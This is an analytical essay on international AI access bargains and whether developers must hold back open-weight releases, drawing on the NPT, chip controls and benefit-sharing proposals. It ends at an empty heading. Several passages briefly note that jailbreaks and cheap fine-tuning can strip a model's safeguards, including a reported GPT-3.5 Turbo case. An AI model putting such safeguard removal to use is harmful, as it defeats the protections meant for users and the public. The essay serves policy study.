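# Must leading AI developers stop releasing open models for an access bargain to hold?

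## What an AI access bargain is and what open release does to it

An AI access bargain is an agreement in which states accept limits or safety duties on artificial intelligence in return for access to advanced AI systems or a share of their benefits. Researchers have been drafting such agreements since 2023, often modeled on the treaty that governs nuclear technology. The agreements address the risk that the most capable systems, which a few countries build, could cause harm anywhere if used carelessly or maliciously. A government with no leading AI company has little reason to accept burdensome rules for other people's technology, so the drafters propose giving it access to that technology in return. This offer is valuable only if the government could not get much the same technology without signing. It can already get some models without signing because their developers publish them for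 anyone to download.

### Hosted access and downloadable weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Producing the weights is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites estimates that the computing used to train two 2023 models cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

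A developer can offer hosted access to a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send requests to the model. The developer can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights. Anyone may then download, run and alter the model, even if the training data and code stay private. People often call such models "open source", though *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that the field has never agreed on what the term means.

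With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can look for signs of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute points out that it can also add safeguards, such as content filters, at points of access that it fully controls. When someone downloads the weights, requests run on that person's hardware and the developer sees none of them. The same model can be available both ways. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of Z.ai, a Chinese developer that can safeguard its own hosted service but not the copies that others run.

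Price is less clear-cut. Users of a hosted model usually pay a subscription or a fee for each token, the fragment of text by which providers measure use. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 OpenAI charged individuals $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus wherever they lived, and that a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of annual income per head in low-income countries. Open weights are free to download, but running a large model takes specialised chips and electricity, which can be expensive. A government without its own computing power has to rent it.

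A host can also end access, for one user or for a whole country. As of January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. Hosting also lets a developer fix a model after release. If somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, the developer can patch the hosted model for every user. The developer cannot patch or recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

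The last difference is that someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, whereas a user of a hosted model can change only what the developer chooses to expose. A health ministry might fine-tune a model to make it work in a local language. Others might do it to remove the safeguards, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as quick and cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists arbitrary modification, use without oversight and irreversible spread among the things that make open-weight models hard to manage.

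### The nuclear bargain

The usual template for an access bargain is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, they promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all fissile material in their peaceful nuclear activities.

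Article IV contains most of what they get in return. It confirms the right of all members to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it commits those "in a position to do so" to help others develop it, with regard to the needs of poorer regions. In Article VI, all members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA cannot itself punish a state that cheats. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), inspectors report to the agency's board, and the board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. The board referred Iran to the Council after an opposition group exposed its secret programme in 2002. The resulting sanctions led to a deal in 2015, the United States left it in 2018, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance.

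The clause that matters most for open models is in Article III, which also makes the reward conditional by restricting everyone who could supply it. No member may provide fissile material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The rule also covers buyers outside the treaty, so a government cannot escape inspection of its imported fuel by declining to join and then buying from a member.

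Wasil and colleagues find the same use of rewards elsewhere. For example, the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons supports its members' peaceful chemistry. However, some governments in the Global South consider the nuclear programmes a disappointment. The physical comparison with AI is also loose, because a shipment of reactor fuel goes to one country, which uses it up, while one upload of a model's weights can supply every country at once.

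### Access bargains proposed for AI

Not all proposals for international AI agreements are access bargains. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate development above a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model. The suggested thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such rules address who may train a model, but they do not by themselves determine who may have it afterwards or give a state with no large training projects a reason to sign up.

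*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes the plainest exchange. Its name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread civilian nuclear technology under international control. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI to a common safety standard, share its benefits widely, and coordinate to keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. The shared benefits would compensate members for following the rules, and the controls on non-members would keep outsiders from undercutting them. Recipients could choose among subsidised use of models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training of local experts, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to advanced AI hardware and software.

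The scheme depends on the United States and its allies, which account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe worries that a state might join, collect computing equipment or model weights, and then defect and keep them. Benefits therefore have to be generous enough to attract members but of little use to a member that defects, and hosted access meets both conditions far better than handing over model weights. If a developer in a member state published the weights, it would cause the leak that O'Keefe worries about even if no member defected.

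*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies, as meeting minimum standards. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries advanced chips. Certification could require a state to write these penalties into its own law, so that members don't go easy on outsiders. Aviation already works roughly like this. A UN agency audits each state's oversight of air safety, and the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that oversight falls short. The proposal also includes an international body to share safe AI technology, but the main reward for joining is being able to sell to other members.

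Belfield (2024) sets out a third version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would set and monitor safeguards, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar exports of the most advanced chips to states that did not meet them. Belfield thinks this leverage would last because chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation goes out of date within years or even months, so a state has to keep buying.

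The United States and its allies would also pool money with private companies to train the most advanced models jointly. Participating countries could then all connect to one central API. Alternatively, the project could send the weights over secure channels to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this second route to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them. This route falls between hosted access and publication, and it shows that a bargain can include sharing weights without publishing them.

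Belfield assumes that training a leading model will keep getting more expensive, up to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which would put it beyond nearly every company and all academic and open-source groups. If that is right, few actors will be able to make such models, but many could still have them if even one well-funded developer releases one openly.

Open release weakens the part of each of the three bargains that consists of access to models, which is a large part of O'Keefe's offer and of Belfield's joint project, and a small part of Trager and colleagues' scheme. A published model can replace subsidised access to a similar hosted one, but not an export market or a shipment of chips. Because a downloaded model needs chips to run, restrictions on hardware keep some force even against states that get the software for free.

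### Gifts and payments

Access to models is also only one form of what Dennis and colleagues call benefit-sharing, which covers efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They distinguish three approaches. Governments and companies can share the resources for building AI: computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems, through measures ranging from subsidies and lower prices in poorer countries to open-weight release. Or they can share the financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. Resources help a country build its own systems, but each is less useful without the others, since chips do little for a country without engineers. Access to finished systems saves the recipient the cost of developing them. Money is the most flexible, but the companies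 that would have to pay are likely to resist.

The GovAI report also identifies three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in low- and middle-income countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. The third motive is geopolitical, since leading states may use benefits to win partners, gain markets or secure cooperation on safety. Dennis and colleagues call the first two altruistic. These aims can conflict within a single programme. A recipient that must promise not to develop competing models, or must use only the provider's cloud services, gets the benefit but loses some self-determination.

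Belfield makes a related distinction between moral arguments for sharing and deals. The moral argument is that everyone should share in the gains from AI because everyone bears some of the risk. A deal trades benefits for something the other side has, as international biodiversity agreements do for access to genetic resources. For AI, the recipient might offer adherence to safety rules. All states may gain when the rules are widely kept, but each is tempted to leave the burden to others, and tying access to compliance gives each more reason to comply. The recipient might also agree not to race, since a state confident of receiving a share could gain more from cutting back its own AI projects than from a risky competition to be first. Dennis and colleagues warn, however, that some models of such races suggest sharing technology narrows the gap and draws in states that would otherwise have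 stayed out. The giver may also want only diplomatic support, which is unrelated to safety.

A block of free hours on an American model for a ministry in Nairobi could be a gift or part of an exchange. A gift does more good the more people it reaches, but an exchange requires that the provider can withhold access from governments that refuse the terms and cut it off from those that later break them. Hosted access can serve either purpose, depending on the conditions attached. A published model can only be a gift, because its developer can no longer withhold it or take it back.

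Once a model's weights are published, members and non-members of the bargain can both use them, and nobody can recall them. The bargain may then have little to offer a state whose free substitute, the best model it could use without joining, is nearly as good as the one in the bargain. One position is that the bargain will hold only if leading developers first accept open-release restraint, a commitment not to publish the weights of models above a stated capability threshold. A second is that open release already shares the benefits, and reaches people whom no treaty would. A third is that the United States gains more when the world builds on American open models than when it turns to Chinese ones. A fourth is that restraint would mainly protect the companies already in the lead, by removing their cheapest competitors in the name of safety.

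## The argument that restraint is a precondition

What an access bargain adds for a state is the difference between the value of the access on offer and the value of its free substitute. Against that difference stands the cost of its obligations, which might include inspections, safety rules that slow down its own companies, or an AI programme that it has to give up. It has reason to join if:

*value of access − value of free substitute > cost of obligations*

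When a developer publishes a strong model, it makes the free alternative to the bargain's access more valuable. Other states may then find the provider's offer no longer worth accepting, even if the access and terms stay the same. If leading developers are likely to keep publishing strong models, the bargain therefore needs them to commit to stopping before the other states sign.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Several works on AI agreements contain parts of it, but none of those discussed below contains all of it.

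### The joining condition in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that access is worth 100 a year to a state and that its obligations cost 20. The best model it can use without joining is worth 60. Joining gains it 40, more than the obligations cost, so it joins. Then a developer publishes a better model, worth 85. Joining now gains the state only 15, so it refuses. With these obligations, the state has no reason to join once a free substitute is worth 80 or more.

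The release leaves the state better off. Under the bargain, its access was worth 100 and its duties took away 20, leaving 80. Outside the bargain, it now has 85 and no duties. The release harms everyone who would have been safer if that state had kept the rules.

A bargain with lighter obligations still holds after the same release. If the burden of the obligations is 10 instead of 20, a gain of 15 still outweighs it and the state joins. A duty to report serious accidents might be that light, but a duty to stop developing advanced AI would not be. The argument for restraint is strongest when the bargain requires something as demanding as that second duty.

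States will also value the same published model differently, because even with free weights they need chips and engineers, which cost money. A state with its own data centres might value the new model at 85. A state that would have to rent computing power abroad might value it at 70, so it would still gain 30 by joining and would stay. One release could therefore split the membership, and the states best equipped to build and run AI, whose compliance probably matters most, would be the ones to leave.

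### Models that are already on sale

Dennis and colleagues raise a concern similar to the free-substitute problem when they warn that efforts to share AI's benefits may be redundant, because markets might spread those benefits widely and quickly on their own. They had some evidence for this in early 2025. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using hosted models was falling. They concluded that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier of AI capabilities.

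Dennis and colleagues ask whether anyone needs to organise the sharing of AI. The wide spread of open models is welcome from that standpoint, but it weakens an access bargain because a provider cannot trade what everybody already has. Dennis and colleagues also discuss making access conditional on joining safety agreements, but they do not consider how open models could make that access redundant.

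Their evidence also exposes a gap in the argument for restraint. A state outside the bargain does not need open weights if it can buy hosted access like any other customer. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate monthly use of a leading hosted model cost about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A ministry could easily afford that, even where it would be a heavy burden for a private person. In the example above, suppose that the provider sells the state the same model it offers to members, worth 100, for 15. The state's best alternative to joining is worth 85 again, and the bargain fails although nobody has published any weights.

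A provider that wants access to work as an inducement must keep its weights private. It must also either refuse to sell to non-members or offer members something that is not on general sale, such as a large subsidy, reserved capacity or a stronger model.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States government could use AI's benefits to win international agreements, Justen (2024) is mainly interested in offering other states a stronger model than they could buy. Justen expects some advanced AI to spread abroad simply because American companies sell it. But powerful general models that are easy to misuse might not reach ordinary customers, especially if the government works closely with the developers. The United States could then offer other states a model one to three generations behind its best, which might still be better than anything else they could get. Justen adds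 that this depends on how closed American development becomes. That condition is the closest the essay comes to the argument for restraint, but Justen does not discuss what happens to the offer if a developer publishes a comparable model.

The essay gives more detail on how to share a model without losing control of it. The provider could host the model, which would let it monitor, filter and if necessary end a recipient's use. It could also offer narrow models built for a purpose such as healthcare, or limit how fast a model runs or how many copies run at once.

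Justen also separates benefit-sharing from what the essay calls power-sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient. Sharing the weights of a leading model counts as power-sharing, as does sharing offensive military technology or a veto over key decisions about AI. Justen admits the line is blurry, but thinks the United States might have to share power to obtain something as large as the end of another state's advanced AI programme. China, for instance, might fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep a powerful technology to itself. If that is right, weights are among the most valuable things a provider could trade, and a developer that publishes them gives them to every state without getting anything in return.

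### Why the promise has to come first

A government deciding whether to sign does not know what developers will publish next year, so it has to value the offer according to the releases it expects. In the example, the free substitute is worth 60 now and would be worth 85 after a release. If *p* is the probability of that release, the expected value of the substitute is 60 + 25*p*, and the expected gain from joining is 40 − 25*p*. The government joins if this gain exceeds 20, so *p* must be below 80 per cent.

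That threshold depends heavily on the cost of the obligations. If they cost 30 instead of 20, the state joins only if the chance of release is below 40 per cent. The same calculation applies to a release that is certain but late. If the obligations cost 20, a ten-year agreement is worth signing as long as the release comes more than two years in, because the gains before the release outweigh the losses after it.

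These calculations assume that the state cannot leave. If it could leave without losing anything, it would have no reason to worry about future releases when it signed. It would join today, use the access, and leave once someone released a good enough open model. Restraint would then affect how long the bargain lasted but would have little effect on whether it began.

Serious agreements tend to make leaving difficult, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, either disable its larger clusters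 of AI chips or move them out of the country. A state that accepts such terms has to consider releases many years into the future.

The provider's incentives make a release more likely after the state signs than before. Suppose the provider values the state's compliance at 50, and publishing its model would be worth 10 to it in users, reputation or influence over technical standards. Before the state signs, the provider has good reason to hold back, because it would lose the deal by publishing. Once the state cannot easily leave, the provider can publish and get both benefits, worth 60 in total. A state that foresees this will treat the release as certain and refuse to sign, leaving the provider with only the 10 it gets from publishing.

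Economists call this a time-consistency problem, in which a promise worth making stops being worth keeping once the other side has acted on it. The provider would get 50 instead of 10 if it could bind itself to its promise, which is the reason for asking for restraint as a precondition. Other states cannot rely on a provider that merely happens not to be publishing models at the moment.

Justen regards credibility as a key difficulty for any deal of this kind. The breach that the essay has in mind is a provider that stops supplying what it promised, but several of its remedies would also apply to a promise not to publish:

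- The United States could build a record of keeping smaller promises about AI before it asked anyone to rely on a large one.
- Congress could ratify the commitment as a treaty.
- The parties could proceed in small steps that each can reverse. China might halt an AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.
- Both sides could place money or other resources with a neutral third party and forfeit them if they defected. Justen calls this idea speculative.

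Reversible steps would protect a state well against a release, because the state could withdraw its own concessions even though nobody could take back the model. The deposit would work if the provider would forfeit more than it could gain by publishing, which in the example means more than 10. Breaking a promise not to publish would also be easier to detect than breaking most arms control promises. Inspectors may struggle to find a secret training project, but a developer cannot publish a model secretly, so the members would know about a breach at once.

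It is less clear who should make the promise. Governments sign treaties, but the models mostly belong to companies. Justen concedes that the American government may never have much to share beyond higher tax revenue, because the benefits of AI may go mainly to the companies that build it. A pledge by the government not to release open models would therefore mean little unless domestic law bound the developers.

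Voluntary pledges by companies have a discouraging precedent. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that AI companies commit to donating a portion of their profits above some very high level. Companies would commit before they had earned that much, when the pledge would cost them little. OpenAI later adopted a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for a nonprofit. By early 2025, according to press reports that Dennis and colleagues cite, it was planning to move away from this structure to attract investors. A promise not to publish a model would probably come under similar pressure, because it is easy to make before the model exists but becomes a sacrifice once the model is finished and a competitor has just released one.

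Justen raises a harder problem that none of these remedies would solve. Very advanced AI might make the leading state so strong that it could break almost any commitment with few consequences, and other states that expected this might refuse even deals they wanted. This problem threatens promises of money or access more than it threatens a promise not to publish, since a state that far ahead would have little reason to give its best models away.

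### Inducements that a download does not replace

The argument so far assumes that the provider offers only access to models. If it offers other things too, the state adds their value to its gain from joining, and a release may no longer determine whether it joins. In the example, the release left the state's gain from joining 5 below the burden of its obligations. Any other benefit worth more than 5 that the state could get only by joining would make joining worthwhile again.

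The MIRI treaty relies mainly on controlling chips. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025, and requires approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. But its articles on training, chips and research do not ban publishing weights as such. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and Scher and colleagues expect the weights of many of these to be openly available. They consider it infeasible to stop people using models that are already public but feasible to prevent large modifications, so the treaty caps any further training of existing models at 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

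The draft treaty does bar members from publishing banned research, a category meant for work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could agree now on standards for open-weight models in connection with biological weapons and similar dangers. Neither measure is meant to keep the treaty attractive by keeping models scarce.

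Members would instead get hardware. By default, the treaty allows sales of AI chips to members and bars sales to everyone else. Members could keep clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) if they housed them in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues describe members' ability to make and own chips without other states acting against them as a positive incentive to join.

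Publishing a model does not weaken that incentive and may strengthen it, because a state that gets a good model for free needs chips to run it. Suppose that membership also brings chips worth 30 to the state. After the release, it gains 15 from access and 30 from chips, so it joins easily. Scher and colleagues suggest that if hardware controls proved too weak, members could also stop non-members from renting chips remotely or using hosted models. That would prevent non-members from buying access commercially instead of joining.

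Chips work as an inducement only while the members control the supply. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. They add that China is developing its own supply chain. Better training methods also weaken the members' control, because they let outsiders do more each year with the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. This is one reason their treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

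A coalition can also penalize states for staying out. Trager and colleagues propose trade penalties, and the MIRI treaty goes much further. Its members could impose sanctions on a state that was trying to build superintelligence, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. In the example, a penalty worth 10 would be enough to reverse the refusal. Such an agreement would survive an open release, but it would rely less on offering access and more on threats.

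Money is the simplest inducement. In the example, a payment of slightly more than 5 would restore the deal, so the provider could publish its model and pay the difference. Restraint is therefore not strictly necessary, even where access to models is the main offer. But the provider might not be willing to do this, because it would have to pay every member that the release had made reluctant, and pay more each time somebody released a better model. Justen adds that states might speed up their AI programmes to be paid more for stopping them.

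Governments have offered only small sums so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved almost $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. An American partnership on inclusive AI pledged $100 million. Potential recipients might not believe larger promises. Dennis and colleagues expect them to be sceptical, partly because only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. A promise to pay states to ignore free models would thus face the same credibility problem as a promise not to publish them.

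Security guarantees would lose less of their value if capable open models were released, because no published model can defend a country's borders. Justen's list includes protection in a war, in extreme cases under the American nuclear umbrella, as well as help against terrorism and better missile defences. Some of the smaller items could lose more value, since a capable open model might replace part of the help with cybersecurity. The guarantees that open models cannot replace are also the most burdensome for the provider, and it is hard to imagine the United States extending them to dozens of countries for the sake of an AI agreement.

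The last kind of inducement is a say in decisions. Justen suggests that the United States could let other states add their own tests to the evaluation of its models, invite them to join its safety research, or give them a formal role in deciding when to deploy a system. Published models would partly erode this inducement, since a vote on how to deploy one company's model is worth less when another company has given away something similar. But if the members could vote to block the release of the provider's weights, the provider could not collect their commitments and then publish. That vote would also solve the credibility problem, but it would give foreign governments a veto over American companies.

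Restraint therefore looks necessary only for a bargain in which access to models is most of what the state receives, the obligations are heavy, and the state can run a published model well. Chips for Peace could be such a bargain if it gave its members mainly subsidised models, but O'Keefe's list of possible benefits also includes computing capacity and cash. Even under these conditions, the provider's restraint does little if another developer publishes a comparable model.

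### Withholding for leverage and withholding for safety

Another reason to restrict open release does not depend on what any state would accept in a bargain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that on the present course developers will openly release highly capable models, and that this would greatly increase the danger from malicious users, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Such a halt becomes harder as highly capable models spread.

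Barnett and Scher's agenda lists about 400 questions for other researchers, including when governments should restrict open release and how they could do so, but does not propose a rule. Its suggested tests for a model include whether the world could still carry out a halt after the model had spread and whether the model would make AI research five times more productive. Barnett and Scher also ask whether developers could train capable models that are safe to publish because nobody could adapt them to dangerous tasks. They discuss benefit-sharing separately, as a possible part of a long-term moratorium, and do not ask whether open release would weaken it.

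An agreement meant to prevent epidemics has failed if a published model could help someone start one, even if chips and security guarantees have kept every member in the agreement. Restraint is then necessary to the agreement's purpose, whatever it does to the incentive to join. But this argument justifies withholding different models from those that would weaken that incentive. A specialised biology model might be very dangerous but of no interest to most ministries, so its release would hardly affect what they would accept in a bargain. A government might instead refuse to sign because of an open model that translates, tutors and drafts documents well, even if that model is nearly harmless.

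Only the need for leverage could justify keeping that second model private. The provider would be withholding a useful and fairly safe technology from everyone to get governments to accept safety rules in exchange for access. When a general-purpose model is both dangerous and widely useful, danger and leverage are both reasons to withhold it, so the case for restraint is much easier to make.

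## The argument that open release is already a form of benefit-sharing

Supporters of open release object to holding back a fairly safe model for leverage, because they see the model itself as the benefit to be shared. In their view, a developer that publishes its weights has already done what an access bargain promises, because people in every country can use an advanced AI system without their governments signing anything. They argue that a rule against publishing would take that access away and then offer governments only part of it back, with conditions.

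Dennis and colleagues list three ways to give people access to a finished system: applications such as ChatGPT, APIs and downloadable weights. Recipients avoid the cost of developing the system themselves, and that cost is growing. Dennis and colleagues thought the computing for a single training run might cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Open weights also give local developers more freedom to alter the model, which makes it cheaper to build applications for a particular country. India's government made support for Indian applications built on open-source models a core part of its IndiaAI programme.

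Ukraine chose Google's open-weight model Gemma as the basis for its national language model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting digital minister, writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". A ministry that runs a model on its own machines can also keep citizens' records there instead of sending them to a provider, as a hosted service would require.

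Supporters add that open weights come without political conditions. A government can download a model without admitting inspectors, giving up an AI programme or siding with the United States or China. The download itself has no such conditions, but the Tony Blair Institute points out that both countries hope to draw others towards their technology by exporting open models. A model may work best with one country's chips or cloud services, and Huawei has sold access to the Chinese model DeepSeek as part of its cloud business in South Africa. A country's applications may also come to depend on one family of models. Civil-society coalitions quoted by Third World Network add that open-source models often rely on privately owned systems for hosting and distribution. A state can end these dependencies without breaking a treaty, though it may have to pay for new hardware or rewrite its software.

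### What governments have said

UN member states came close to this position in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. They promised more investment in "digital public goods", a category that includes open AI models, to help meet the UN's development goals (quoted by the Digital Public Goods Alliance, DPGA 2026).

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is more cautious. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, agreed that open-source AI applications can, "where appropriate", make AI systems easier to adapt and to use on a large scale. The declaration does not mention model weights. It takes note of a charter on wider access to AI, which is voluntary and includes no safety duties.

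Some governments were more specific at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records Bangladesh asking for investment in lightweight open-source models trained on the languages and cultures of the Global South. Peru's representative thought that open models could do much to narrow the divide between countries, but only if public institutions learned to use them, since otherwise a gap in access would become a gap in use. The minister from Ireland, a wealthy country, made a similar case for open-weight models, citing local innovation, language diversity and digital sovereignty. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also called for open-source AI in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*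 (2026), partly to keep countries from depending on a single supplier.

These governments regard open models as a benefit, but not as enough. Bangladesh also wanted a global AI fund and cheap access to computing power for the poorest countries. The South Centre wanted compulsory technology transfer, and argued that access without the ability to use AI is not inclusion. Lesotho's deputy minister told the session that networks reach the whole country but only half its people have internet access. In their summary, published by the UN's digital technology office as *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting's co-chairs concluded that countries need capacity and "not access alone". These statements also do not settle whether developers should publish their most capable models, which is what open-release restraint would stop.

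### Gomes on restriction without an alternative

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting open models could do more harm than good. The paper begins with the distribution of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run large models. According to a 2024 study that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with GPUs. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States also had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China had about 15 per cent.

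A country without this hardware cannot train a large model, but it can send its data to a foreign provider or download a model that someone else has trained. Gomes is thinking mainly of smaller open-weight models, which local developers can adapt and run on ordinary servers, though slowly. Gomes cites tests of DeepSeek models in which GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as ordinary processors.

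The concentration of hardware is well measured, and it makes open weights important to these countries. But restraint would apply only to models above a capability threshold, and a model small enough for an ordinary server may well fall below it. Gomes notes that such models may also escape the heavier duties in the European Union's AI Act and treats this as a weakness of the law. A country that depends on small models would welcome a similar exemption, though it might not last. Small models keep improving and could eventually exceed a fixed threshold. Developers also often make them by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of stronger models, and restraint on the most capable models could leave fewer strong open models to distil from.

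Hosted models are also becoming cheaper. The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes replies that cheap hosted access makes a country dependent on a foreign platform instead of foreign hardware, and that its data still passes through somebody else's servers.

Gomes then predicts that if governments restricted open weights without offering a supervised alternative, some users would turn to unapproved tools, others would rely more on foreign cloud services, and others would move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would know less about how people used AI, and the danger might not fall.

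The evidence for this prediction is indirect. In 2025 the US Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025. But the smugglers were evading controls on chips, the employees were breaking workplace rules, and Hugging Face grew while developers were free to publish models. None of this shows what users would do if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models. Some evasion is reasonable to expect, but its scale is conjecture.

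The prediction also combines two different losses. Developers already can't see what people do with downloaded weights. If restraint pushed those people towards a foreign cloud service, their country would lose some independence, which is a real drawback, but oversight would improve because the provider could see more of what they do.

Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where somebody can audit it. An access bargain based on hosted models would provide roughly that, so Gomes's warning applies much more strongly to restraint alone than to restraint as part of a bargain. Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities.

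Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses part of the problem, because users can remove the safeguards from some hosted models too. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20. This is good evidence that hosting alone does not make a model safe. However, a host can screen the training examples or close the fine-tuning service, options a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

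### Governing the chips instead

Gomes would rather regulate hardware than the distribution of weights. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, partly because software is so easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The proposal relies partly on FlexHEG, a design that would add a tamper-proof security processor to AI chips. The processor could prove that a chip's owner was following agreed rules without revealing the owner's data or model. Gomes suggests three rules to start with:

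- Every training run above a set size would leave a signed record of the computing and hardware it used.
- Models at roughly the current frontier would run only as registered copies, to prevent unauthorised duplication.
- Chips would regularly confirm that they still complied, and would lose some capabilities if they missed a check.

An international body similar to the IAEA would oversee the system. Regional authorities, set up under organisations such as the African Union, would check compliance so that richer countries did not control the whole process.

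Parts of this technology exist as prototypes, but the full system does not. Older chips without the new processors would remain in use for years, and researchers are still working on ways to verify large training runs. Gomes also recognises that governments could use such controls for surveillance or to punish rivals, and that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce the risk of misuse, but a country could still lose access through a decision made abroad.

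The rule on registered copies is also hard to reconcile with the case for openness. A leading model that people could run only as a registered copy would not be open-weight in the usual sense. For the most capable models, the scheme therefore comes close to open-release restraint enforced through chips.

### Other ways to achieve the aims of openness

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues credited open release with allowing outside scrutiny, speeding up progress and spreading control over AI. But they expected that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, so they looked for other ways to achieve the same aims. For example, developers could give outside researchers special access to test a model, or give the public a say in how companies develop and use AI.

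Dennis and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to benefit-sharing. They suggest that developers could at first offer their most advanced systems through "structured access", using APIs that limit how much customers can change a model.

Hosted services can deliver some of the benefits. El Salvador's vice-president told the United Nations session in Geneva that an agreement with Elon Musk gives the country free use of xAI's technology and provides an AI tutor for each pupil in its public schools. This arrangement did not require open weights, but it depends on the continued goodwill of one company.

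Control is harder to replace. A foreign government may have a vote on how a company deploys its model, or permission to test it, and still be unable to keep using the model if the company objects. Bornyakov's case for Gemma depends on being able to do that. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research group Digital Futures Lab, took a middle position in Geneva. Aneja thinks some dependence is inevitable and wants countries to be able to manage it on their own terms, partly by developing their own tools for evaluating AI systems. Hosted access could allow this if the provider let recipients run their own tests, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to own what it uses.

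### When an offer becomes coercive

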